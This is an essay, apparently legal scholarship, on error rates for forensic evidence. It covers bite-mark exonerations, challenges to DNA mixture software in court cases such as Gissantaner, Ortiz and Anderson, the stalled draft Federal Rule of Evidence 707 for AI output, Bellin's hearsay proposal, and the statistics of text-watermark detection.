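Cadaver experiments also give something close to an error rate for the weaker statement that a suspect "cannot be excluded." Miller and colleagues reported in 2009 that examiners could not rule out more than 16 percent of the decoy sets of teeth. If that rate held in real cases, failing to exclude a suspect would multiply the odds that the suspect was the biter by at most about six, even if examiners never wrongly excluded the true biter. Sauerwein and colleagues expected real bites to be harder to judge,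 because cadavers do not struggle, bruise or heal.

Doing much better than this is difficult because an ethics board may not allow researchers to inflict realistic bites on living people. The *Marx* court wondered whether orderly experiments would ever be possible. The difficulty of testing explains why the error rate is missing, but the side offering the evidence still has to show that it is reliable.

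The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) concluded in 2016 that bite-mark analysis was far from foundationally valid, because examiners could not consistently agree on whether a mark was a human bite and could not identify who had made it with reasonable accuracy.

Forensic dentists objected to the NIST review in *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. They complained that the review's broad generalizations showed a lack of expertise in their field, and that NIST should have asked a range of odontologists to comment on the main findings. But NIST had drawn on a 2019 workshop of almost 50 people, including practitioners, who concluded that a bite in skin would not record enough detail to identify an individual. It had also invited public comments on the draft for two months.

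The final version, in March 2023, reached the same conclusions. Soon afterward, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023), the NIST-supported organization that coordinates forensic standards announced that its dental subcommittee does not write standards for recognizing, comparing or identifying bite marks. The ABFO's 2018 guidelines had already stopped endorsing testimony that unconditionally links a mark to one person. They allowed dentists only to exclude or not exclude a suspect, but NIST found that the data do not support those conclusions either.

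### Steven Chaney and the Texas commission

In June 1987, John and Sally Sweek were killed in their Texas apartment. There were no eyewitnesses, but police noticed a mark on John Sweek's left forearm. Two dentists testified that it was a human bite and that Steven Chaney had made it at the time of the murders. One of them, James Hales, called it a "perfect match" and put the chance that someone else had made the bite at "one to a million," a figure he said came from the literature. Little research exists on how common particular dental patterns are, so it is hard to see what literature could have supported that figure. Chaney received a life sentence, and an appeals court affirmed his conviction in 1989.

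The same two dentists had worked on an earlier Texas case, according to the Innocence Project's *Texas Forensic Science Commission to Investigate Bite Mark Evidence*. A forensic dentist's testimony that Joe Sidney Williams had bitten a murder victim helped convict Williams and Calvin Washington. In 2001 DNA excluded both men.

The Innocence Project complained on Chaney's behalf to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates forensic methods. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Lives in Balance, Texas Leads Scrutiny of Bite-Mark Forensics*, forensic dentist David Senn argued at a hearing that bite marks could play a limited role, helping to show which of a few obvious suspects was the likely offender or to exclude others. Choosing among a few people is easier than identifying one person from a whole population, much as closed-set tests are easier for firearms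 examiners. But choosing this way only helps if the mark is a bite and the biter is among the suspects.

In February 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that Texas courts not admit bite-mark comparisons until researchers had established criteria for recognizing a human bite and tested whether examiners could apply them reliably. Richard Alpert, a prosecutor on the commission, called the method "too subjective" and said he was ready to do without it in court. The commission could not bind judges. It also ordered a review of past cases, according to the Innocence Project's *In a Landmark Decision, Texas Forensic Science Commission Issues Moratorium*.

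Chaney spent 28 years in prison. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals granted him relief in December 2018, with the state's agreement. According to Justia's *Ex parte Steven Chaney* (2018), the court found that every piece of the trial evidence was questionable or "has since been undermined or completely invalidated."

The Innocence Project counts 32 people since 1982 who were convicted largely on bite-mark evidence and later exonerated. As with fingerprints, exonerations cannot give an error rate, but they can rule out some claims. At Hales's odds, 32 false matches would take about 32 million comparisons with innocent people, far more than forensic dentists have made.

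### Jimmie Duncan

Louisiana courts took almost as long to overturn the conviction of Jimmie Duncan. In 1993 his girlfriend's toddler, Haley Oliveaux, died after he left her alone in a bath. Michael West, a forensic dentist, matched marks on her body to Duncan's teeth. In 1998 a jury convicted Duncan of murder, and he went to death row. Webster (2025), in *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis*, reports that a video shows West pressing a mold of Duncan's teeth into the child's body. West did not testify at the trial because the ABFO had suspended him for misidentifying tooth marks. West has since said that he no longer considers the method reliable enough for court.

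In April 2025 Judge Alvin Sharp threw out Duncan's conviction, finding the bite-mark analysis "not scientifically defensible." Defense experts had also testified that the death looked like an accidental drowning. The Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously affirmed his decision on June 29, 2026. Duncan was the tenth prisoner freed after a conviction that rested partly on evidence from West and Steven Hayne, a pathologist who often worked with him (Webster, 2026, *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner*).

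The video gives some support to blaming West and Hayne, rather than the method, for these ten cases. Chaney's case is better evidence against the method, since the problem there was an ordinary expert's confidence. Even so, a field with measured error rates and an agreed procedure would have had a better chance of noticing that West's matches were wrong.

Examining the science late also put Duncan at a disadvantage, because the burden of proof shifted from the prosecution to him after his conviction. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, he had to prove it "much more probable than not" that no rational juror would have found him guilty in light of the new evidence. Reutter (2026) notes in *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims* that the ruling was the first under Louisiana's factual-innocence statute. It overturned Duncan's conviction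 but did not decide whether Louisiana judges could admit bite-mark evidence in future trials.

District Attorney Robert Tew told the justices that he did not need bite marks to place Duncan alone with the child. Webster and Flynn (2026) report in *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* that Tew has until June 2027 to decide whether to retry Duncan.

### Whether new data should reopen an old ruling

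Tew's office had defended the conviction partly by arguing that bite-mark analysis was an accepted method in 1998. This argument has some merit, because if every new study reopened every old ruling, courts would keep rehearing the same disputes and parties could not rely on settled law.

Prosecutors made a fuller version of the argument in a fingerprint case, *State v. Lee*. A jury had convicted French Lee of two restaurant burglaries, and only fingerprints linked him to them. The trial judge had admitted the prints without a hearing on reliability, citing more than a century of acceptance in New Jersey. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025), a research center at Duke University's law school, urged the state's highest court not to create a "century exception" for evidence that courts have long used. It added that early rulings had relied on arguments that fingerprint examiners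 now disavow. Responding to this and other outside briefs, the State of New Jersey (2026) argued that a "costly and time-consuming" hearing would serve "just to re-establish what is already known."

The New Jersey Supreme Court sided with Lee on this point in *State v. French G. Lee* (2026), decided the same day as Duncan's case. New Jersey had replaced the *Frye* test with the Daubert factors for criminal cases in 2023. It kept older rulings in place but required judges to revisit them when the science behind the evidence had changed. The justices held unanimously that the two national reports, from 2009 and 2016, raised questions that a century of practice could not resolve. They also criticized the defense for challenging such familiar evidence without witnesses ready.

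The court's reasoning seems right because reliability is a question of fact. A 1975 ruling on the law cannot establish how often dentists are wrong, particularly when the judges who made it said that nobody had done the experiments. Prosecutors in New Jersey can at least present the black-box studies at a hearing, and may well win it, but prosecutors defending bite marks would have no comparable studies to offer.

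The justices appointed a special adjudicator to hear the fingerprint evidence and recommend whether judges should admit it and, if so, with what limits. Lee's conviction stands in the meantime.

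## DNA mixture software, measured mostly by its makers

Researchers have run dozens of tests of DNA mixture software on samples whose contributors they knew, whereas they never established an error rate for bite marks. The software's developers helped write most of the published studies, and judges disagree about whether that matters. Because the software outputs a number instead of declaring a match, a single error rate does not describe its accuracy well.

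### Why mixtures are hard to read

Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places on the human genome, called loci, where DNA varies widely from person to person. The variants are called alleles, and a person has at most two at each locus, one from each parent. A machine charts the alleles in a sample as peaks. If the sample came from one person, the analyst sees one or two peaks at each locus and can compare them directly with a suspect's.

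When a sample contains DNA from several people, all their peaks appear on the same chart. The NIST review *DNA Mixture Interpretation* compares this to fingerprints deposited on top of one another. Five alleles at one locus could come from three people or from four. Copying the DNA also creates small false peaks beside real ones, known as stutter. An allele may not show up if its owner left only a few cells, and two people who share an allele produce a single peak. Laboratories began to see many more mixed samples after about 2004, when police started sending them the skin cells that people leave on guns, phones and steering wheels.

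At first, analysts interpreted mixtures by eye, using methods that PCAST called subjective and poorly defined. Many laboratories now use probabilistic genotyping software. John Buckleton, a forensic scientist at a New Zealand government institute, created STRmix in 2011, and more than 45 American laboratories had adopted it by 2021. Its main rival, TrueAllele, belongs to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company founded by Mark Perlin.

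### A ratio instead of a match

With STRmix, the analyst first tells the program how many people contributed to the sample. The program then tries millions of combinations of genetic profiles and scores how well each would explain the peaks. It uses the scores to compare two explanations: that the suspect and some unknown people left the DNA, or that only unknown people did. The result is a likelihood ratio:

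likelihood ratio = probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of these peaks if the suspect did not

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not. The ratio is a Bayes factor, like the one in PCAST's formula, so it multiplies the odds based on the other evidence. Treating a ratio of 1,000 as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

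The ratio does not show how the DNA reached the object, and it assumes that the laboratory made no mistake. PCAST noted that in DNA analysis, technical and human failures may be hundreds of times as common as coincidental matches. If a laboratory's mix-ups implicate an innocent person once in 10,000 cases, even a ratio of 49 million should multiply a juror's odds by only about 10,000, because a mix-up is much more likely than coincidence to produce a false result.

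### Why one error rate fits badly

The invented counts below show what researchers might find if they ran a program on the DNA profiles of 10,000 people who had contributed to laboratory-made mixtures and 10,000 who had not.

| Likelihood ratio | Contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 300 | 9,900 |
| 1 to 100 | 700 | 95 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Above 10,000 | 6,500 | 0 |

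Researchers usually count any likelihood ratio above 1 for a non-contributor as a false inclusion, which gives a false positive rate of 1 percent in this study. If a laboratory reported only ratios above 100, the rate would be 0.05 percent. The study found no false inclusions above 10,000, so the upper confidence bound on the rate there is about 1 in 3,300. It would mislead a jury to give the 1 percent figure for a defendant with a ratio of 50 million, or the figure for ratios above 10,000 for a defendant with a ratio of 50.

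Researchers therefore look at how large the ratios for non-contributors get and at whether the ratios are the right size (calibration). In the table, contributors received ratios between 100 and 10,000 about 500 times as often as non-contributors did. Those ratios are the right size because 500 falls within that range. If the figure had been only 20, the program would be exaggerating the evidence, even though its false positive rate might still look low.

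Mathematics limits false inclusions if the program's model is correct:

P(ratio of *x* or more, for a non-contributor) ≤ 1/*x*

Every result with a ratio of at least *x* is at least *x* times as probable for a contributor as for a non-contributor. The probabilities of all such results for a contributor add up to at most 1, so a non-contributor has at most a 1/*x* chance of getting one. Tests can check this limit at modest ratios, but confirming it at a ratio of 49 million would take about 147 million independent comparisons without a failure, at the 95 percent level. A very large ratio therefore depends on the program's assumptions about how DNA behaves, which tests can check only at lower ratios.

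### The range that studies cover

PCAST's 2016 limit of three contributors, with the smallest supplying at least 20 percent of the DNA, reflected what researchers had tested adequately. The few studies of four- or five-person mixtures often used DNA from only a few sets of contributors, and sometimes from only one, so they provided little evidence of how the software handles different patterns of shared alleles.

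That summer, in a murder case in upstate New York, STRmix and TrueAllele had given different results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, about 1 percent of the total. The judge excluded the software evidence for insufficient validation, and a court later acquitted the defendant. PCAST then met with both developers. Buckleton agreed that the software needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. Perlin argued that testing was unnecessary because his method mathematically could not implicate anyone wrongly. PCAST disagreed because any such program makes assumptions about stutter and missing alleles that could be wrong. Perlin's position is also hard to reconcile with a 2014 study he wrote with Virginia's state laboratory, which reported a false positive rate of 0.005 percent.

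The developers of STRmix responded to PCAST in 2018 with a study that pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, some with five or six contributors. The year before, the FBI had published its own validation of the program on mixtures of up to five people. A federal judge in Minnesota relied on both studies in 2020 to accept STRmix for four-person mixtures.

Defining a range takes more than the number of people and the size of the smallest share. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites a list of more than 20 factors that affect how well the programs work, including the quality of the DNA and whether any contributors are related.

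NIST published the final version of its review in December 2024. In *United States v. Anderson*, the Third Circuit's ruling on TrueAllele, Bove (2026) compared it with the 2021 draft. NIST had dropped a passage about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA, but it still found too little public data for an "external and independent assessment" of the software. The lack of public data limits what outsiders can check, but it does not mean that the software is inaccurate.

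### United States v. Gissantaner

In September 2015, police in Michigan found a pistol in a locked chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house. The chest belonged to Cory Patton, who also lived there and had the only key. Gissantaner had a felony conviction and faced at least 15 years in prison if found guilty of possessing the gun. The case against him rested almost entirely on DNA from the gun's surface.

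STRmix estimated that three people had contributed 68, 25 and 7 percent of the DNA. The 7 percent amounted to about 49 picograms, the DNA of eight or nine cells. The program gave a ratio of 49 million to 1 in favor of Gissantaner being a contributor, which rated as "very strong support" on the state police laboratory's scale.

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Neff (2019) appointed two experts and then excluded the result. One expert, Michael Coble, recommended admitting it. The other, Dan Krane, objected that a laboratory's validation study should set a limit beyond which analysts stop relying on the program, and that the Michigan summary set none. The government then produced tables showing that the laboratory had tested samples with equally small contributions, but they left out the likelihood ratios and false positive rates. Neff concluded that the government had not shown that the program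 was reliable for a sample like this one.

Krane accepted that it might take tests of many millions of non-contributors to find one with a ratio as high as Gissantaner's. The dispute was about whether that figure applied to a tiny contribution analyzed in this laboratory. In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court told judges to look for this kind of gap. A group of evidence scholars filed a brief on appeal about the testing and peer review factors, according to Duke Law (2020).

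The Sixth Circuit reversed the decision in March 2021. Writing for the court in *United States v. Gissantaner*, Sutton (2021) held that Neff had misread the Daubert factors. The testing factor mainly concerns whether a method can be tested, so the jury should weigh complaints about the quality of the tests. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed STRmix, and at least two of the studies came from people with no connection to its development. Sutton considered this more than enough, because anonymous reviewers provide independent scrutiny even when developers write the articles. On error rate, he cited a study of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture. STRmix had excluded 99.1 percent of them, and most of the rest had received low likelihood ratios.

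Sutton also found that the laboratory had tested suitable samples, including one in which a contributor supplied only 4 percent of the DNA and another in which the smallest contributor supplied 26 picograms. If the false positive rates from those tests were missing, the defense could raise that in cross-examination.

These tests are a good answer to the claim that the laboratory had never tried the program on such small amounts. But a list of tests without their results does not show how often the program was wrong, and the government had the burden of showing reliability. Peer review does not show the error rate either, because reviewers read a paper and seldom rerun the software. For that reason, PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to oversee the studies. Sutton was stricter about the independence of Krane, whose firm employed one of the defense's experts, than about that of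 the developers.

A program can correctly estimate that someone supplied 7 percent of the DNA and still have trouble identifying that person's alleles. Neff could therefore trust STRmix's estimate of 7 percent but doubt its results for 7 percent contributors, a position Sutton found puzzling.

In 2022 a federal court in Ohio, which is also in the Sixth Circuit, refused to exclude DNA mixture evidence in *United States v. Carney*.

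### Counting the contributors in United States v. Ortiz

In 2024 a federal judge in San Diego excluded a STRmix result with an even larger ratio (Curiel, 2024, *United States v. Ortiz*). Police had found a gun in a car carrying Francisco Ortiz along with the driver, the driver's mother and the mother's friend. The police laboratory's analyst, Adam Dutra, decided that five people had left DNA on the gun, and the program gave a ratio of 542 million in favor of Ortiz being one of them. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five people, and under its rules any sample from six or more was unsuitable.

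Krane, testifying for the defense, saw twelve peaks at several loci, which implies at least six people. Dutra thought two of the peaks were false. But a parent and child always share at least one allele at each locus, so if the mother and daughter in the car both contributed DNA, the ten peaks that Dutra accepted would represent at least eleven alleles, and therefore at least six people. Nobody had told Dutra who was in the car.

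Analysts often miscount the contributors when a mixture contains DNA from five or more people. In the 31-laboratory study, they counted correctly in 98 percent of three-person mixtures but miscounted 64 percent of five-person mixtures and every six-person mixture, always counting too few people. In the San Diego laboratory's own study, the analyst miscounted 45 percent of five-person mixtures. In casework, the analyst's count is one of the program's inputs, but an error rate for the software alone leaves out these mistakes.

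The government argued that a miscount would not matter, because it tends to lower the ratio for a true contributor and rarely implicates anyone else. Where the San Diego laboratory had undercounted, the highest ratio for a non-contributor was 539, about a millionth of Ortiz's. The argument is reasonable, but none of the studies had examined what a miscount does to a six-person mixture. Curiel refused to extrapolate, citing *Joiner*, and observed that the laboratory itself did not follow the government's theory, since it declined to analyze six-person samples as if they came from five.

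Sutton had treated the size of Gissantaner's ratio as reassuring, because false inclusions mostly come with low ratios. Curiel held that a judge must assess the method and cannot infer its reliability from the size of the ratio it produces. A large ratio is reassuring if the program's assumptions fit the sample, but it cannot show that they do. The judges also differed on the 31-laboratory study. Sutton took it to show that laboratories had validated STRmix for contributors with small shares of the DNA, while Curiel read it as supporting five-person mixtures if the suspect supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA.

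Ortiz had not challenged STRmix in general, so the ruling leaves the program usable within its tested range. A federal judge in San Francisco had ruled the same way about a program called Bullet in *United States v. Williams* (Orrick, 2019), a case over DNA on the door handle of a rental car in which two men were shot. The judge found too little evidence that the sample came from four people, the most for which the laboratory had validated the program. When the laboratory reran the analysis assuming five people, the ratio dropped substantially.

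### State v. Pickett and the source code

Defendants have also asked to see the source code, the instructions programmers write to create the software. Cybergenetics treats TrueAllele's code as a trade secret. On February 3, 2021, in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the code to the defense under a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it. The trial judge would then decide whether TrueAllele met the Frye test, which New Jersey still used in criminal cases.

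Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, explain the court's reasoning. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in TrueAllele's favor, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The court thought it circular to use a developer's own studies to deny the defense the means of rebutting them. It also considered FST, a similar program built by New York City's laboratory. After a federal judge ordered the release of FST's code, an audit found an undisclosed step that dropped some loci from the calculation and could overstate the evidence against a defendant.

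Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. In *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, Elson argued that testing had exposed the FST problem and that the code had only confirmed it. Buckleton and colleagues had written in a 2020 article that they knew of no programming error found by reading code. Even in programs with public code, testing had found the mistakes. An international commission of forensic geneticists had also advised in 2016 that thorough validation should reveal coding errors and that examining code is not useful in court. Elson noted that Perlin had written none of the studies alone, and that publication lets independent scientists challenge the results.

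These are serious arguments, although Buckleton, who sat on the commission, has an interest in the answer. Elson's comparison with Microsoft Word is weaker. She wrote that anyone can validate Word by typing and seeing the right letters appear. But the right ratio for a crime-scene sample is unknown, so nobody can tell by looking at a ratio of 49 million that it should have been 49,000.

Abebe and colleagues accept part of each side's case. Reading the code can show whether a program carries out its intended method, but not much about how often its results are wrong. Existing validation studies also have limits, partly because the people who conduct them often have a financial or professional interest in the software. Abebe and colleagues propose letting defense lawyers run the program on samples that resemble the one in the case and are chosen to expose the program's weaknesses. This would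 be more useful for measuring an error rate than the code alone.

Courts have mostly refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code, declining in 21 of the 24 proceedings Cen and colleagues found in which the parties had fought over it. This pattern held under each admissibility test. Courts applying tests based on *Frye* still reached opposite results, with California's *Chubbs* decision in 2015 refusing disclosure and *Pickett* ordering it. The *Chubbs* court reasoned that the defense expert already understood TrueAllele's method from patents and published articles, so she had not shown that she needed the code. Cen and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a "Catch-22," because a defendant may need the code to show why the code matters. Their count covers only one product, and some defendants who failed to get the code had other ways to test the program.

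### United States v. Anderson

The Third Circuit's March 2026 ruling in *Anderson* shows what such access can include. Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification. The state laboratory could not say whether DNA from the gun matched his, so police sent the data to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele reported a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The government offered the defense the use of a computer running TrueAllele, the profiles in the case, about 27,000 other profiles and a log of changes to the code, but not the code itself.

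Bove held that this was enough, because the defense could have tried to show that the program gave wrong answers. Anderson's expert had inspected the code in an earlier case under a protective order. He wanted more access than he received, but he identified no specific fault. The defense relied on an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which does little to show whether any error in TrueAllele affects its ratios.

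The court's treatment of the error rate is less convincing. It accepted the 0.005 percent figure from Perlin's Virginia study and cited his estimate that a false positive at Anderson's ratio would occur about once in 146 trillion times. No study could observe an event that rare, so the estimate has to come from a calculation that assumes the model is right, which the defense disputed. Better evidence came from five programs by other developers, which all gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. But Cybergenetics ran that comparison itself, and all the programs used the same laboratory data, so an error in the data would have affected them all.

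Perlin had also helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele before the court. Bove, like Sutton, considered this a subject for cross-examination. The defense's experts testified that computer scientists and software engineers do not generally accept TrueAllele, but the court held that only acceptance in the forensic DNA field counted. Most people in that field who use such software work for or with the laboratories that chose it, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a program is accurate.

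The Ninth Circuit had been more cautious in *United States v. Russell* (2024), an unpublished ruling that relied partly on the NIST draft. It held that a trial judge's failure to conduct a *Daubert* hearing on STRmix was not harmless error. Bove distinguished the case because Anderson had received a full hearing. The Third Circuit also covers New Jersey, so a defendant there might obtain TrueAllele's code in state court under *Pickett* but be refused it in federal court.

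## AI output offered as evidence, and the draft federal rule for it

Prosecutors normally present DNA software results through a human analyst, so Rule 702 allows a judge to examine the software before the jury hears about it. When no expert presents a program's result, it is unclear whether any federal rule requires the same examination. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, has worked on AI evidence since 2023. It has proposed a new Rule 707 to cover results presented without an expert, but the rule has not been adopted.

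### How AI output can bypass Rule 702

If a forensic scientist relies on an AI program, the judge can ask whether the program is reliable, because the scientist's opinion depends on it. A party might instead call a lay witness who only ran the program. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition offered by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

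A party might also offer AI output without a witness. Rule 902(13) accepts a written certificate that an electronic process produced a record. The certificate shows that the printout came from the program, but not that the program was right. Rule 901 mentions showing that a process "produces an accurate result," but it sets a low standard. The judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the item to be what the party claims, whereas under Rule 702 the judge must find the testimony more likely than not reliable.

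Some machine output does not need expert testimony. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, gave the committee the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but she thought that an AI tool's inferences about patterns or relationships in the data should have to meet Rule 702's requirements. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that a judge could now admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

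### The text published in August 2025

The committee decided against amending Rule 702, which covers every kind of expert and had changed only in 2023. It drafted a separate Rule 707 for "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Output that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it would have to meet Rule 702's requirements. The draft rule exempted "simple scientific instruments." The committee published the draft for comment in August 2025, partly to find out whether anyone needed such a rule, and did not commit to adopting it.

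The committee heard testimony on January 15 and 29, 2026. Lawyers at the first hearing were skeptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026). The second hearing brought the most extensive opposition so far, though the criticism seemed constructive, according to Overley's *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It* (2026). The committee received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May gives a total of more than 70 comments.

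The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" was too broad. A writer for Above the Law, a legal news site, pointed out that a calculator is a machine and a spreadsheet generates numbers. The committee agreed and later changed the wording.

The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That is true when an expert testifies, but it does not address a printout offered with a certificate. The Department of Justice argued that judges could demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. But Rule 611 does not require them to, so defendants in different courtrooms could get different protection.

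The Department also considered the rule premature, saying that AI evidence offered without an expert had not yet become a problem in court. Furman said a few commenters agreed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that such evidence was already being offered, especially in criminal cases, and Owens said that federal defenders were seeing it. Both sides could be describing what they have seen, since evidence admitted without objection seldom shows up in court rulings. The dispute is partly about who should bear the burden of waiting for a rule. If the defenders are right, that burden falls on defendants who face untested output now.

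Other critics feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Some commenters worried that parties would read the rule as permission to do without experts. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards for human experts, according to the group's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

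Several commenters wanted standards written specifically for machines instead of those in Rule 702. The committee declined, because the same program would then be subject to one set of standards when an expert presented its output and another when no expert did.

### The redraft of May 2026

The main question left for the committee's meeting on May 7, 2026 was whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, offered three versions. One always required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the third, under which a party ordinarily needs an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence," but a judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances."

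The redraft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence." Using a 2020 statute, it defined the term as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It dropped the exemption for simple instruments and instead exempted facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as a driving distance from Google Maps. It also required the party offering the evidence to give its opponent reasonable notice. The Department of Justice still preferred no rule and worried that the definition would cover ordinary courtroom technologies that combine AI with other software.

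Even under this version, the expert might persuade the judge before trial and never appear before the jury, so jurors would see a result that nobody could be cross-examined about. The committee's draft note to the rule, which would guide judges in applying it, recommends that they consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong.

### What the draft note requires of an error rate

According to the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand." The San Diego judge applied the same requirement to DNA software in *Ortiz* when she refused to extend results for five contributors to a sample that probably had six. For systems that learn from data, judges should also ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case. A facial recognition program trained mostly on faces from one group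 may make more mistakes on faces from other groups.

The note also recommends that judges consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access, for instance through research licenses. The appeals courts in *Gissantaner* and *Anderson* left the developers' role in validating DNA software largely to cross-examination. Under the note, a judge would consider that role before deciding whether to admit the evidence. The rule would not cover those two cases, however, because experts presented the software's results.

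The error rate matters most when nobody can explain how a system reached its answer. Judge Richard Sullivan, a committee member, worried in 2024 that there might be "no witness who's able to explain how the machine can learn," as quoted in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. He said such a system might still be reliable but could not go through the traditional *Daubert* analysis. The draft note advises judges to exclude unexplained output in most cases, but it allows a party to overcome the problem if an expert describes how the system was trained and the party shows, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate.

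PCAST had reasoned the same way about fingerprint and firearms examiners, whose judgments nobody can inspect step by step. Researchers can test an AI system on thousands of problems with known answers more cheaply than they can test human examiners, so testing is a realistic way to make up for the lack of an explanation. It is also demanding, because the answers have to be known and the problems have to resemble the case.

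The note does not specify how low the rate must be, which kind of error counts, or whether judges should look at the estimate or its upper bound. For example, a facial recognition program that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people would return about 1,000 wrong people from a database of a million photographs. A judge who asks only for "a low rate of error" could admit the match without learning how the police found the suspect.

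### The pause and the October symposium

The redraft differed so much from the published text that the committee would have had to publish it again. Members decided instead to discuss it with AI experts and practicing lawyers in the fall, along with draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Rule 901(c) would cover fabricated items passed off as genuine, whereas Rule 707 concerns output that everyone acknowledges came from AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that, because of the delay, Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years.

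The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston, according to Govly (2026), which reposts official notices. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from an organization of corporate defense lawyers, participants in a symposium planned for that month were to consider whether either rule was necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

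If the rule were shelved, judges could still follow the reasoning in the draft note, but a party offering AI output without an expert would continue to have no clear duty to show an error rate.

### Bellin's hearsay proposal

In an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The hearsay rule generally bars a witness from repeating what another person said outside court to prove that it was true, because the jury cannot see that person cross-examined. The rule currently covers only statements by people, so a witness may be able to repeat what an AI system "told" them. Under Bellin's proposal, judges would use the framework of hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

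The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit, since the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. This is a reason to doubt that the existing rule applies, but it doesn't show that extending the rule would be a mistake, because courts exclude many human statements precisely when the speaker is unavailable for cross-examination. An essay on Haub Advocacy, a law school blog, raises a better objection, which is that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. Courts admit an "excited utterance," for example, because a startled person has little time to invent a lie, and that reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system.

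Bellin's proposal would block the police officer's testimony in the ChatGPT example more directly than Rule 707, since the testimony would be inadmissible unless an exception applied. It would do less to establish an error rate, because judges usually apply hearsay exceptions by looking at the circumstances of a statement, not by counting how often similar statements are wrong. Rule 807, a residual exception for trustworthy statements that fit no other category, might let judges consider validation studies, but they would still have to decide what a good study looks like. Roth described a related problem in an earlier article, *Machine Testimony*. Courts have treated machine output as hearsay, as physical evidence and as a method behind an expert's opinion, and Roth argued that these attempts are incoherent and do not give jurors enough help in judging machines.

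### Watermark detection

It can be hard to establish an error rate for an AI-related tool such as a watermark detector. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in an AI system's word choices that a detector can look for. The European Union's AI Act and a California law require AI companies to mark some AI-generated content, so courts may soon see detector results. A lay witness could paste a disputed letter into a detector and report the answer, which is the kind of evidence Rule 707 was meant to regulate.

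One common method, KGW, uses each token (a word or part of a word) to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before choosing the next token. The system then favors green tokens. In human writing, if the lists are the same size, about half of the tokens should be green. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the detector calculates:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A high *z* suggests a watermark. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags a text of 50 tokens only if at least 40 of them (80 percent) are green. For a text of 500 tokens, the minimum is 295 (59 percent). A watermark that makes two thirds of the tokens green would be detected in the long text but not in the short one.

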